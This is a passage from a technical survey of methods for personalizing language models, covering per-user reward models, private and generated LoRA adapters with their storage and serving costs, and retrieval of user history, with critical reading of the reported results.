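LoRe's published results, by contrast, showed very high accuracy on real data. While trying to reproduce them, Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code that prepared the data. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. The model could use this punctuation to identify the chosen response without learning anything about preferences.

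The held-out data had the same flaw, so testing did not expose it. After the researchers formatted both responses identically, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from. LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected their published figures.

The corrected code also overfits its training data. On Community Alignment, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones, less than the unmodified Skywork model. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% of its training choices and 67% of new ones. People who choose inconsistently cannot be 98% predictable, so a score that high is a reason to check the data first.

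### Positive results with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each chose the better of two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the person's weights. For the other 15 prompts, volunteers chose between the usual answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version adapted to their weights. They were not told that the test had two halves. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

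This is a real effect, and PReF achieved it with shared scores learned entirely from simulated users. But the comparison was with GPT-4o's default responses, and the volunteers may have had similar tastes. If most of them liked shorter answers, for example, a single adaptation for everyone could have won just as often. Giving each volunteer a response adapted to another volunteer's weights would test whether adapting to the individual mattered. The interval is also about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would produce, so results probably varied a lot from person to person.

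In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned two years later and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, and the second received a description of the participant in its prompt. The third was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM choices, and the fourth also learned a vector for each participant.

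Participants preferred both trained models to the unmodified model and to the one with a description in its prompt. But adding personal vectors gave only a marginal gain over training on the pooled choices. The test may understate what fresh data could do, because participants had supplied little data and their tastes could have changed over the two years. Still, nearly all of the improvement over the unmodified model was possible without knowing who the user was, so comparing a personalized model only with an unmodified one can be misleading.

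Two new papers report gains in predicting real people's choices. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of data by using responses that nobody has rated. Its system learns a rough model of each user from a few comparisons, predicts which unrated responses that user would like, and trains on the confident predictions as well as the original comparisons. The paper compares this system with a shared reward model and with Meta Reward Modeling, a method from *One Adapts to Any* (2026) that learns starting weights a model can adapt to a new user in a few steps.

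| Accuracy for new users | Shared model | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 89.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Reddit TL;DR (real) | 64.3% | 68.4% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena (real) | 78.1% | 78.4% | 77.2% | 81.0% |

On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, PerSPL's gain over the shared model is about the size of the variation between runs. On TL;DR the gain is nearly six points, but the shared model was a weak baseline. It scored 63.2% for known users, below the 64.5% of a Skywork model not trained on TL;DR, and its results varied by several points between runs. Part of PerSPL's advantage could therefore come from learning the annotators' common preferences more reliably, as happened in Reward Basis Decomposition.

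*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns each of a person's past choices into one of a limited set of learned codes, then combines those codes with the current conversation to predict what the person will choose. For PRISM participants who were not in the training data, a Llama model with three billion parameters correctly predicted 60.2% of choices, compared with 56.6% for a shared model. With eight billion parameters, the gain shrank to 1.4 points, within the margin of error. Meta Reward Modeling did no better than the shared model at either size, and LoRe did worse.

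### Why the results conflict

Two findings count against a shortage of data, the obvious explanation for the PRISM result. The planted preferences were detectable with 15 pairs per person, and the people with the most data in Community Alignment gained nothing. However, those people made fewer choices than their pair counts suggest, because picking one response out of four produces three pairs. Their median of 225 pairs probably represents about 75 decisions. That is enough to detect a strong preference, but distinguishing a 55% preference from no preference takes about 400 decisions. More data per person might therefore reveal further preferences, but they would be slight.

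Inconsistency lowers the accuracy that any model can reach with real people. Suppose that people contradict themselves 25% of the time when they answer the same question twice, the figure that Xu and Jurgens cite for annotators. They would then give their usual answer about 85% of the time, since 0.85² + 0.15² is roughly 0.75, and a perfect model could be right 85% of the time. The best result in Eldagla and colleagues' test was 67%. For inconsistency alone to limit accuracy to that level, people would have to repeat their own choices only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random answers. Inconsistency explains much of the gap between real and simulated users, but probably not all of it.

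There is good evidence that the responses in PRISM were too similar. Zhang and colleagues replaced the participants' choices with those of a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one value, such as tradition or self-expression. This simulated an ideal user with plenty of data. Models trained on these choices still hardly moved towards that value, because the original responses rarely differed on it. When the researchers generated responses to represent diverse values, fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time.

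But Community Alignment used this technique to generate its responses, and the personal weights didn't help there either. So similar responses can't be the full explanation, unless people differ in ways that even the more varied responses don't capture. PReF avoids part of the problem by choosing questions that distinguish between users. In simulation, it learned as much from 15 such questions as from more than 40 random ones.

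The frozen embeddings are harder to rule out as an explanation. Skywork was trained to predict which responses people in general prefer, so its embeddings may have lost details that matter only to some people. The planted preferences can't test this, because Eldagla and colleagues defined them as directions in those same embeddings, and their artificial population has the same limitation. EpiPersona retrains the language model, which could recover lost details. Its gains of 1.4 to 3.7 points on PRISM suggest that frozen embeddings lose some of this detail, but not a great deal. Training in the PRISM-X experiment also changed the language model itself, and the personal vectors still added little.

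That leaves the possibility that the preferences people express in these datasets are mostly shared. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each. The first half's direction predicted the second half's choices 67.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the second half's own direction. When they used only one shared score, the method could reverse that score for anyone whose taste was the opposite of the average. It did so in 13 of 1,000 cases, too few to affect accuracy.

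This seems to contradict the international survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which many people clearly preferred religious or secular replies. But the researchers had chosen the survey's responses to differ in values. In everyday comparisons, one response is often clearer or more complete, and most people prefer it. Personal values decide only the remaining cases, so a model can get nearly all of those wrong and lose little average accuracy, even if they matter most to the user.

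Prompts may also reveal some of a user's preferences. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different things, so a model trained on pooled choices can learn to suit its answer to the kind of person who asks such a question. For example, someone who asks for a prayer probably doesn't want a secular reply. Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so a shared model can pick up such patterns, leaving less for a personal vector to explain. Earlier research that used subreddit labels had the same problem, since the question often revealed the community.

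I don't expect any single dataset to show how much each explanation contributes. Asking the same people some questions again would measure how inconsistent their answers are, and testing each person's weights on other people would show how specific the weights are to that person. Few of the positive results include both checks.

### From accurate scores to better answers

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests personalization with pairs of responses meant to differ only in how well they suit the user. It starts from users' questions, their past questions, and a list of what each user wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that met these wishes and another that avoided them. Human raters then scored how well each response met the wishes, from 1 to 5. The responses written to meet them averaged about 4.9, and the others about 1.5. On factual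 accuracy the averages were about 5.0 and 4.6, so general quality was similar but not identical.

The resulting 2,830 pairs fall between simulated and real data, because the questions and wishes belong to particular users but a model wrote the responses and the users never chose between them. Without any information about the user, the best model, again Gemini-3-Flash, picked the right response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues explain that personal wishes partly overlap with what people want in general, which fits the finding that shared preferences account for most of what reward models can predict.

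Giving the reward models the user's past questions made them less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often improved, when a separate model first inferred from those questions what the user probably wanted. The questions evidently contained useful information that the reward models could not extract by themselves.

High accuracy on such a benchmark is useful only if it leads to better answers. To check, Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, then had a language model grade the picks against the users' wishes. The correlation between the reward models' ranking on the benchmark and their ranking by the quality of the picks was 0.26. When the researchers used the reward models to train a policy instead, the correlation was 0.37. Older personalized test sets drawn from PRISM and Chatbot Arena had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The new benchmark looks better,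 but with only six models a correlation of 0.37 can easily arise by chance.

Personalized responses are also hard to grade. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict human ratings of such responses reached a correlation of only about 0.3. The stronger language models tested as judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did about as well. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so the paper recommends having the person who receives a response judge it.

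Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each of the 530 participants, which let them compare simulated judgments with real ones. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real ones. They were much worse at predicting what a particular participant preferred, and their predictions were far less accurate than people were consistent with their own earlier judgments. They also raised different topics, resembled one another more than real people do, and were more influenced by where a response appeared on the screen. Simulated users can therefore help a developer choose between models for a whole population, but their judgments are poor evidence that a model suits the person it was adapted to.

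## What a low-rank adapter for each user costs and gains

A low-rank adapter personalizes the policy instead of the reward model. It can hold much more information about a user than the eight weights of a factored reward model can, but the service has to create, store and load a separate adapter for every user.

### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's parameters are in weight matrices. Each matrix W₀ turns a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, into another list, h. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

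h = W₀x + BAx

Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns, where r is the adapter's rank. At rank 8, A reduces x to eight numbers and B expands them into a correction to h. Together, A and B hold 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W₀, but every correction must be a weighted sum of B's eight columns.

The developer chooses which matrices to adapt. Adapting two in each of 32 layers at rank 8 gives an adapter of 64 × 65,536, or 4.19 million, numbers. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) used private adapters of this size with Llama 2 7B.

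### One private adapter per user

OPPU is short for "one PEFT per user", where PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Training has two steps. The developer first trains a single adapter on everyone's data, so that the model learns the task, and merges it into the model. Then each user gets a second adapter, trained only on that person's history. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, write the result for one matrix as

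Wᵤ = W₀ + sBA + s′BᵤAᵤ

where s and s′ are fixed scaling factors and only Bᵤ and Aᵤ belong to user u. The history consists of requests paired with what the user wrote or chose in reply, and training makes those replies more probable. OPPU needs no preference comparisons, so it learns what people did, which may differ from what they would like an AI model to do.

The usual test is LaMP, a benchmark in which a model is given a user's past inputs and outputs and must predict the output for a new input. In some tasks the model predicts which of 15 tags the user would give a film, or how many stars they would give a product. In others it writes a news headline, the title of a scholarly article or a paraphrase of a tweet as that user would. A companion benchmark, LongLaMP, has longer texts such as product reviews and Reddit posts.

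For the writing tasks, researchers usually report ROUGE-1, which counts shared words. If P is the share of the model's words that also occur in the user's text, and R is the share of the user's words that also occur in the model's, then ROUGE-1 = 2PR / (P + R). A high score means that the model wrote roughly what the user had written, so LaMP tests prediction and imitation, not values. A model could reproduce a researcher's titles almost perfectly and still give that researcher a religious reply about a loss when they wanted a secular one.

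LaMP's test users also have long records. In the version that Sui and colleagues used, the averages range from 56 past films to 960 past ratings per person.

### Storage for 100 million users

The table compares how much storage the main approaches to personalization would need for 100 million users. The figures assume two bytes per number, a label of ten two-byte tokens, and a written profile of 2,000 characters.

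| Stored for each user | Size for one user | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy of a model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 1.4 million TB |
| A private adapter with 168 million numbers | 336 MB | 33,600 TB |
| A private adapter with 4.19 million numbers | 8.4 MB | 840 TB |
| A written profile | 2 KB | 200 GB |
| A random label | 20 bytes | 2 GB |
| Eight numbers, such as the weights of a factored reward model | 16 bytes | 1.6 GB |

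Both private adapters are OPPU. The larger one, from the PLUME experiments, adapted more matrices and used rank 64. Li and colleagues found that OPPU's results fell sharply when they lowered the rank, so a developer can't assume that the smaller adapter will do as well as the larger one.

Even so, 840 TB would fit on 42 hard drives of 20 TB each, before backups. A company with 100 million users can afford that. Training the adapters and running them quickly are more serious problems.

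### Training, loading and batching

*Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training one user's adapter for a seven-billion-parameter model took an average of 20.44 seconds. At that rate, training 100 million adapters would take one machine 65 years, and retraining them all weekly would take about 3,400 machines running constantly. Training is faster on shorter histories, and took only 0.37 seconds in another test with at most eight examples per user.

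An adapter must also be in the memory of the processor that runs the model before it can be used. On a processor with 80 GB of memory, the model takes up 14 GB, which leaves room for about 7,900 of the small adapters or 197 of the large ones, and fewer in practice because conversations in progress need memory too. Nearly all of the 100 million adapters have to be stored elsewhere. Over a connection that carries 25 GB a second, copying in a small adapter takes a third of a millisecond and a large one 13 milliseconds. A full copy of the model would take more than half a second.

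Giving each user an adapter makes it harder to batch requests. A processor has to read all the model's weights from memory to generate each token, so services process many requests together and share each read among them. A developer can merge an adapter into the model by computing W₀ + BA in advance, and the model then runs at its original speed, but only for one user. For a batch with several users, the system has to compute W₀x for the whole batch and then add each user's BAx. Serving systems such as S-LoRA are designed to compute the two terms separately in this way.

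At rank 8, an adapter adds about 0.4% to the arithmetic for each adapted matrix. For a batch of 64 users, the system must also read the adapters along with the model's 14 GB. The small adapters add 537 MB, or 4%, while the large ones add 21.5 GB, more than the model itself. These estimates are based only on the sizes, and a real system also loses time to scheduling and to many small, separate calculations.

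In Tan and colleagues' tests, a query took 36 milliseconds on average with a private adapter, 31 with a shared adapter, and 462 with the user's full history in the prompt. Queries with a private adapter therefore took about a sixth longer than with the shared one, although the tests don't show what happens when thousands of users with different adapters send queries at once.

### Borrowed and generated adapters

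With Per-Pcs, the developer trains adapters for only a selection of users, cuts them into pieces, and assembles each new user's adapter from the pieces that suit that person's history. This saves training but not storage, because the system keeps the assembled adapter, which in Sui and colleagues' setup was twice the size of OPPU's. The system could instead store a list of the pieces and rebuild the adapter at each visit. The assembled adapter also contains something learned from other people's data, and adapters can leak what they were trained on.

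Profile-to-PEFT, by Tan and colleagues, generates the adapter with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. A language model first summarizes the user's history. The system adds a few past items relevant to the current request and converts the text into an embedding. The hypernetwork takes this embedding and a code for one position in the model, and outputs A and B for that position. During training, the system attaches the generated adapter to the frozen model, measures how well the adapted model predicts the user's later behaviour, and adjusts the hypernetwork to reduce the error.

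Generating an adapter took 0.57 seconds instead of 20.44. Training the hypernetwork took about seven and a half hours, so it saves time overall only after roughly 1,400 users. Because the adapter depends on the current request, the system doesn't need to store it, only the user's history or a summary of that history.

The hypernetwork does use each user's profile. Shuffling the profiles among users reduced accuracy on the classification tasks from 58.1% to 53.5%, close to the 53.2% of the model without personalization. The summary alone gave 56.2% and the retrieved items alone 53.8%, so most of the benefit came from the summary. Training on more kinds of user helped, but adding more users of the same kinds made little difference. This fits the theoretical result that shared components improve when the training users differ in relevant ways.

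Comparisons of generated and private adapters have given conflicting results. Tan and colleagues found their generated adapters better on average, with ROUGE-1 of 0.322 against 0.301 on the writing tasks, although OPPU's private adapters were better at news categories, product ratings and headlines. On tweets, they found that OPPU did worse than the unmodified model. Sui and colleagues, who tested both methods against their own, found OPPU clearly better at film tags (61.9% against 52.1%) and somewhat better at tweets, the reverse of what Tan and colleagues reported. The two papers used different base models and trained the shared part differently, so neither ranking seems safe to apply to a new service.

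The adapters' clear advantage over putting a user's full history in the prompt was speed. In Tan and colleagues' averages, neither kind of adapter did much better than the full-history prompt, which had a ROUGE-1 of 0.310 and a classification accuracy of 57.5%. Accuracy was 58.0% with generated adapters and 56.8% with private ones.

### Adapters on phones

A phone usually has one user, so storing the adapter there avoids a central archive and mixed batches. But training the adapter on the phone is impractical. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that high-end phones have 12 to 16 GB of memory for everything they do. The compressed weights of a typical language model for phones take up 3.2 GB of that, and fine-tuning needs far more memory than answering does.

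The Google researchers therefore train a hypernetwork centrally and send it to the phone. The hypernetwork processes a few examples of the user's writing, using the phone's own language model to save space. It then generates an adapter and can be deleted. The smallest generated adapter in their tests had 630,000 numbers, or 1.3 MB.

They compared this with two alternatives on models of one and two billion parameters, giving each method up to eight examples per user. The table shows the share of users whose ROUGE-1 score was higher than with one adapter shared by all users. The ranges cover two models and two adapter sizes.

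| Task | Examples in the prompt | Individually trained adapter | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 37–61% | 56–60% | 70–87% |
| Reddit posts | 3–50% | 50–60% | 76–83% |
| Scholarly titles | 43–48% | 49–50% | 51–55% |

Chance alone would raise the score for about half the users even if personalization did nothing, so none of the methods achieved much for titles. The generated adapters helped more people for reviews and posts, but the individually trained ones had only eight examples and two training steps. Augenstein and colleagues consider so little data realistic for phones, but the result is weak evidence about users with hundreds of examples.

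The gains were also small, about one point compared with the shared adapter's score of 33 for reviews. On Reddit posts with the smaller model, generated adapters raised ROUGE-1 for 79% and 83% of users, depending on adapter size, but made the user's real text more probable for only 19% and 5%. Individually trained adapters made it more probable for at least 94%. Training the hypernetwork differently improved both measures for most users, though ROUGE-1 rose somewhat less.

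In a check that few personalization experiments make, the researchers gave the hypernetwork a different user's reviews. The score fell from 34.1 with the right user's reviews to 31.9, below the shared adapter's 33.1. The adapters were therefore specific to their users, although part of this could be due to subject matter, since someone who reviews novels tends to keep reviewing them.

Augenstein and colleagues expect the method to fail people who are unlike anyone in the training data, because the hypernetwork can only produce adapters similar to those it learned to make. They expect that only training on such a person's own examples would bring a real improvement. Tan and colleagues tested unusual users by holding out small, isolated clusters, and generated adapters still did better than private ones on average. But those users had longer histories, and the people in an isolated cluster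 are still similar to each other.

### Small changes within a shared space

PLUME keeps training for each user but makes the private part smaller. It starts from the same shared adapter as OPPU and places a small square matrix Cᵤ between the two factors:

ΔWᵤ = s · B · Cᵤ · A

The shared A condenses the input into 64 numbers, Cᵤ mixes them to suit the user, and the shared B expands the result. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, Cᵤ has 4,096 numbers, while a private adapter of rank 64 would have 524,288. PLUME also adds a private adapter of rank 4 for whatever the shared factors can't express. This rank-4 adapter makes up more than nine tenths of PLUME's 11.4 million numbers per user.

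A smaller version, PLUME-s, exploits another redundancy. Li and colleagues found that the parts of a private adapter in different layers were very similar, so PLUME-s uses one correction for all layers and adds only a rank-1 adjustment in each. It needs 3.7 million numbers, 2.2% of OPPU's 168 million. (The paper prints 3.11%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Quality hardly changed. PLUME's ROUGE-1 was slightly above OPPU's on the three long writing tasks and below it on the two short ones, where PLUME-s was slightly ahead of OPPU. Raising the rank of the private part above 4 brought no further gain, which suggests that much of OPPU's large adapter is unnecessary. PLUME-s saved little training time, taking 4 hours 42 minutes compared with OPPU's 4 hours 53 minutes, because each training step still runs the whole language model, however few parameters it adjusts.

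*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentPersonal, which goes further by replacing the square matrix with a list of numbers, one for each shared direction. A separate network infers the list from a few examples, so adding a new user requires no training. Adapting to one example took 0.02 seconds.

### How much of an adapter is personal

Sui and colleagues asked how much private adapters have in common. They trained OPPU adapters on four LaMP tasks, set some users aside, and found the directions in which the other users' adapters changed the model's output most. They then measured how much of each remaining user's update lay along those directions:

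coverage = ‖QᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

Here D is the user's update BA, and the columns of Q are the shared directions. With 32 of 4,096 directions, coverage was 54.1% to 67.9%, depending on the task, compared with 0.78% for random directions.

A control weakens this evidence that people's preferences overlap. The researchers pooled the training examples, divided them at random among invented users, and trained an adapter for each. Directions from the invented users covered 37.7% to 53.6% of the real users' updates. So between two thirds and four fifths of the overlap appears even without real users, presumably because any training on the same task pushes the model in similar directions. Directions from real users covered 14 to 21 percentage points more. High coverage also doesn't mean that users agree, because two users' updates can move in opposite ways along the same direction.

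A second analysis looked at which directions were useful for which requests. These were more similar among one user's requests than between users, but differences between requests from the same user still accounted for 83% of the variation in film tagging and 61% in news categories. OPPU applies the same adapter to every request from a user, so it can't respond to this variation.

### Shared factors and eight numbers

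Sui and colleagues' own method, LINEUP, trains a bank of 32 small shared adapters, called factors, each of rank 4. A summary of the user's history selects between four and 16 of them, and the current request determines the weights of the four that the model uses. The system then adds a correction to the model's internal state h:

h′ = h + Vcᵤ

V is a shared matrix, and cᵤ is a list of eight numbers for user u. Only cᵤ changes for a new user. Its starting value comes from the history, and ten training steps on the user's past examples refine it.

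| Method | Stored for each user | Total for 100 million users | What a new user requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-Pcs | 16.8 MB | 1,680 TB | Selecting and assembling pieces |
| Profile-to-PEFT | No adapter, only text | Depends on the text | One pass through the hypernetwork |
| PLUME | 22.8 MB | 2,280 TB | Training 11.4 million numbers |
| PLUME-s | 7.4 MB | 740 TB | Training 3.7 million numbers |
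| LINEUP | 16 bytes, plus a summary of the history | 1.6 GB, plus 51 GB for the summaries | Ten steps on eight numbers |

PLUME-s takes 98% less space than the large OPPU adapter, but almost as much as the small one. LINEUP's 16 bytes per user leave out the history summary, a list of 256 numbers that takes up 512 bytes. Even with the summaries, 100 million users need only about 53 GB in total. The shared factors and corrections take up 151 MB, so they can stay in the processor's memory, and the system has almost nothing to load when a user writes.

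LINEUP had the best average result on all six LaMP tasks in the paper. The table gives accuracy for film tags and news categories, the average error in stars for product ratings, and ROUGE-1 for the rest. The first results column shows results for one adapter trained on all users' data.

| Task | Shared adapter | Retrieval | OPPU | Per-Pcs | Profile-to-PEFT | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
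| Film tags | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 50.3% | 52.1% | 64.5% |
| News categories | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | – | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Product ratings (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.152 |
| Headlines | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.187 | 0.213 | 0.222 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.564 |
| Tweets | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.522 | 0.548 | 0.594 |

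These results show at least that a service doesn't need millions of private parameters per user to do well on LaMP. The margins are less certain, because each task had about 100 test users or fewer, and three tasks had barely more than one test question per user. For product ratings, LINEUP's advantage over OPPU is about three stars in total across 112 predictions. The retrieval system put only one past record into the prompt, which makes LINEUP look better by comparison.

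The eight numbers improve accuracy only slightly. On film tags, LINEUP scored 63.4% without them, 63.9% with their starting values and 64.5% after training. Replacing the factors chosen from the user's history with a random selection lowered accuracy to 49.7%, close to that of the shared adapter. Most of the personalization comes from the history summary and the choice of factors, so the service must keep at least that summary for every user.

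LINEUP needs little user history. With one past article, it classified news correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 79.3% for OPPU and 75.0% for retrieval, which did worse than no personalization. On headlines, LINEUP scored 0.219 with one past record and 0.222 with the full history, while the shared adapter scored 0.186. OPPU barely improved with more history either. One headline can't reveal much about its writer, so much of the gain on this task probably comes from better shared training rather than knowledge of the user. The pattern was similar in reward models for real annotators, where personal weights added nothing to the shared part.

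### Adapters tested on real people's judgments and answers

LaMP's texts come from real people, but its scores measure only resemblance to what they wrote. Chen and colleagues also tested LatentPersonal on PRISM, in which people rated chatbot responses. An adapter trained on one person's examples mostly did worse than putting the same examples into the prompt. With eight examples, the adapter's ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, was 0.264, against 0.301 for the prompt and 0.305 for LatentPersonal. The adapter's ROUGE-1 was higher with only one example, at 0.284, although its score for personalized content rose with more examples. On that score, the prompt was slightly ahead of LatentPersonal with eight examples, at 5.84 against 5.79. A private adapter seems to be a poor choice for a user with only a handful of rated responses.

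*From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an adapter that has learned a person's texts also predicts that person's answers. It collected the web pages in the Google histories of 150 participants and trained one adapter per person on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each adapter made pages from its owner's history that were left out of training easier to predict, by 0.380 on a logarithmic scale. This improvement was 0.107 larger than the improvement on other people's pages, so more than two thirds of it was not specific to the owner.

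The participants had also taken a quiz of 36 general-knowledge questions with four options each. After the researchers corrected for the model's bias toward certain wordings, the adapters were no better than the original model at predicting which option each participant had picked. The adapters made correct answers more probable, and on questions that a participant had answered wrongly, they shifted probability away from the wrong option that person had picked.

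## Retrieving a user's history, and tests of the text produced

A system can keep a user's past messages as text and put the relevant ones into the prompt, instead of storing what it has learned about the user in an adapter's weights. The language model stays the same for everyone, so this works even when the developer can't change its weights. This method is also the closest to the memory features of commercial assistants.

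### From stored messages to the prompt

Retrieval has four steps.

1. When a user writes a message or picks a response, the system stores the text with the date and the user's ID.
2. An embedding model turns each stored text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When the user asks something new, the same model embeds the question, and the system measures how close it is to each of that user's records.
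4. The system puts the k closest records into the prompt with the question, and the language model answers.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues, who measured the hidden costs of personalization in 13 models, used it in this form:

similarity(q, h) = q · h / (‖q‖ ‖h‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question and h is the embedding of a stored record. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers and the question's was (2, 1). A record at (4, 2) points the same way and scores 1, a record at (1, 2) scores 0.8, and a record at (−1, 2) scores 0. With k = 2, the two highest-scoring records go into the prompt. BM25, an older method, ranks records by the words they share with the question instead of by embeddings, and gives rare words more weight.

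Wang and colleagues' system also has a router that first determines from the question whether to retrieve any of the user's history, since some questions, such as arithmetic problems, don't require it.

Retrieval needs more storage than a written profile but less than adapters. For 100 million users with 200 records each, storing 2 KB of text and a 2 KB embedding of 1,024 numbers per record would take about 80 TB, roughly a tenth of what small private adapters would need.

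A record can be similar to the question and still reveal nothing about the user's preferences. *Less Is Personal* (2026) illustrates this with records from two people that share the same context but imply different preferences. A record can also help only by showing the model what a good answer to this kind of question looks like, which anyone's record could do. The paper's method therefore measures a record's value by how much it adds for this particular user beyond what the prompt already contains, and stops retrieving when further records add nothing.

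### Raw history or a written summary

A language model can summarize a user's history once, and the system can reuse that summary for every question instead of retrieving raw records. According to *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a summary is short but loses information, while retrieval keeps the detail but can bring in irrelevant records.

*Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares retrieval with a summary of the user, or persona, using one frozen model with about seven billion parameters. The persona consists of a description of the user's preferences, a few examples, and some rules, such as which score to give a product that has a defect but still works. The tests came from the LaMP benchmark, with 200 users for each task and a median history of about 188 items.

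| Added to the prompt | Extra tokens per request | News categories (accuracy) | Product ratings (average error in stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Written persona | 250 | 74.5% | 0.455 |
| 3 retrieved items | 300 | 76.0% | 0.290 |
| 5 retrieved items | 500 | 76.5% | 0.285 |
| 20 retrieved items | 2,000 | 79.0% | 0.250 |

On news, using the persona gave three fewer correct answers than using three retrieved items, a difference far too small to show which works better. Using another user's persona gave only 66.5% accuracy, so most of the gain came from having the right person's history. On ratings, the persona barely helped. The model can't work out from a description of someone as a harsh critic whether they would take off one star or two for a loose button, but it might from a few of their past ratings. Having the model find its mistakes and rewrite the persona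 two or three times did not significantly improve on the first version.

Written summaries can also make results worse. *ProTTT* (2026) found that adding only a text profile performed worse than no personalization on several tasks. The model had the profile but evidently didn't use it well.

### Training the summarizer and the reward model together

A summary can fail because the model that wrote it had no information about which details would matter. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with PLUS, which trains the summarizer on how useful its summaries are to a reward model.

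The summarizer reads a few of a user's past conversations and writes a summary of at most 50 or 100 words, depending on the dataset. The reward model then reads the summary and two responses to a new prompt, and predicts which one the user chose. Both models train to raise the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice. Suppose that probability is 80% with one summary and 55% with another. Their rewards are −0.22 and −0.60, so training makes summaries like the first more likely. Training alternates between updating the summarizer while the reward model stays fixed and updating the reward model on the new summaries.

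The table shows how often a reward model with half a billion parameters predicted the user's choice. In Pets, simulated users prefer to hear about either cats or dogs. In UltraFeedback, they differ in which of two or four qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, they care about. PRISM's choices come from real people.

| Test | Shared reward model | Past choices in the prompt | Untrained summarizer | PLUS |
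|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 44.2% | 100% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Pets, with birds and rabbits | 49.5% | 72.5% | 85.8% | 93.7% |
| UltraFeedback, two qualities | 58.1% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 69.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four qualities | 53.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 62.1% |
| PRISM, known users | 59.8% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% |
| PRISM, new users | 62.9% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 59.7% |

The second row shows results for models trained on cats and dogs, then tested on users who preferred birds or rabbits. Models given the raw history did much worse than before, while PLUS had learned to look for the preferred animal, whichever it was. Training the summarizer also mattered more than its size. On UltraFeedback with two qualities, a larger reward model scored only 59.3% with summaries from GPT-4o, which received no such training.

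With real people, the advantage shrinks to three points for known users and reverses for new ones. A shared model that learns both the average and the spread of people's rewards did best on new users, at 65.3%. PLUS had only three past examples per person in PRISM, and Nam and colleagues attribute the result to the dataset's small size relative to how much its users differ.

They also gave the summaries to GPT-4o, and its personalized responses beat its default ones 72% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because another reward model, not a person, judged the responses. That reward model had each user's survey answers about what they value in an AI model. It correctly predicted only 62.3% of new users' real choices, no better than the shared model.

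In another test, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 predicted which response a new PRISM user had chosen. The summary raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1 scored about 74% both with the summary and with no information about the user. Many of the published summaries describe the user as liking detailed and balanced answers, which is true of many people, so they may have helped GPT-4o mainly by describing what people in general prefer. Repeating the test with each user's summary replaced by somebody else's would show whether this is the case.

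Users can read and correct a summary, but a model can apply it clumsily. For example, when a user whose summary mentioned independence asked about the appeal of cats, the model replied that a cat's autonomy might suit the user's appreciation of independence.

### Steering a response word by word

Reward-guided decoding uses a personal reward model's scores to guide the language model as it writes a single response. This avoids training a policy for every user, which takes too much compute, and generating many responses to find the one with the highest score, which takes time.

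At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system takes the most probable ones and gives each candidate v the score

score(v) = log π(v | x, y) + λ · rᵤ(v | x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response so far, π is the shared language model, rᵤ is user u's reward model, and λ sets how strongly the reward counts. The token with the highest score becomes part of the response, and the process repeats.

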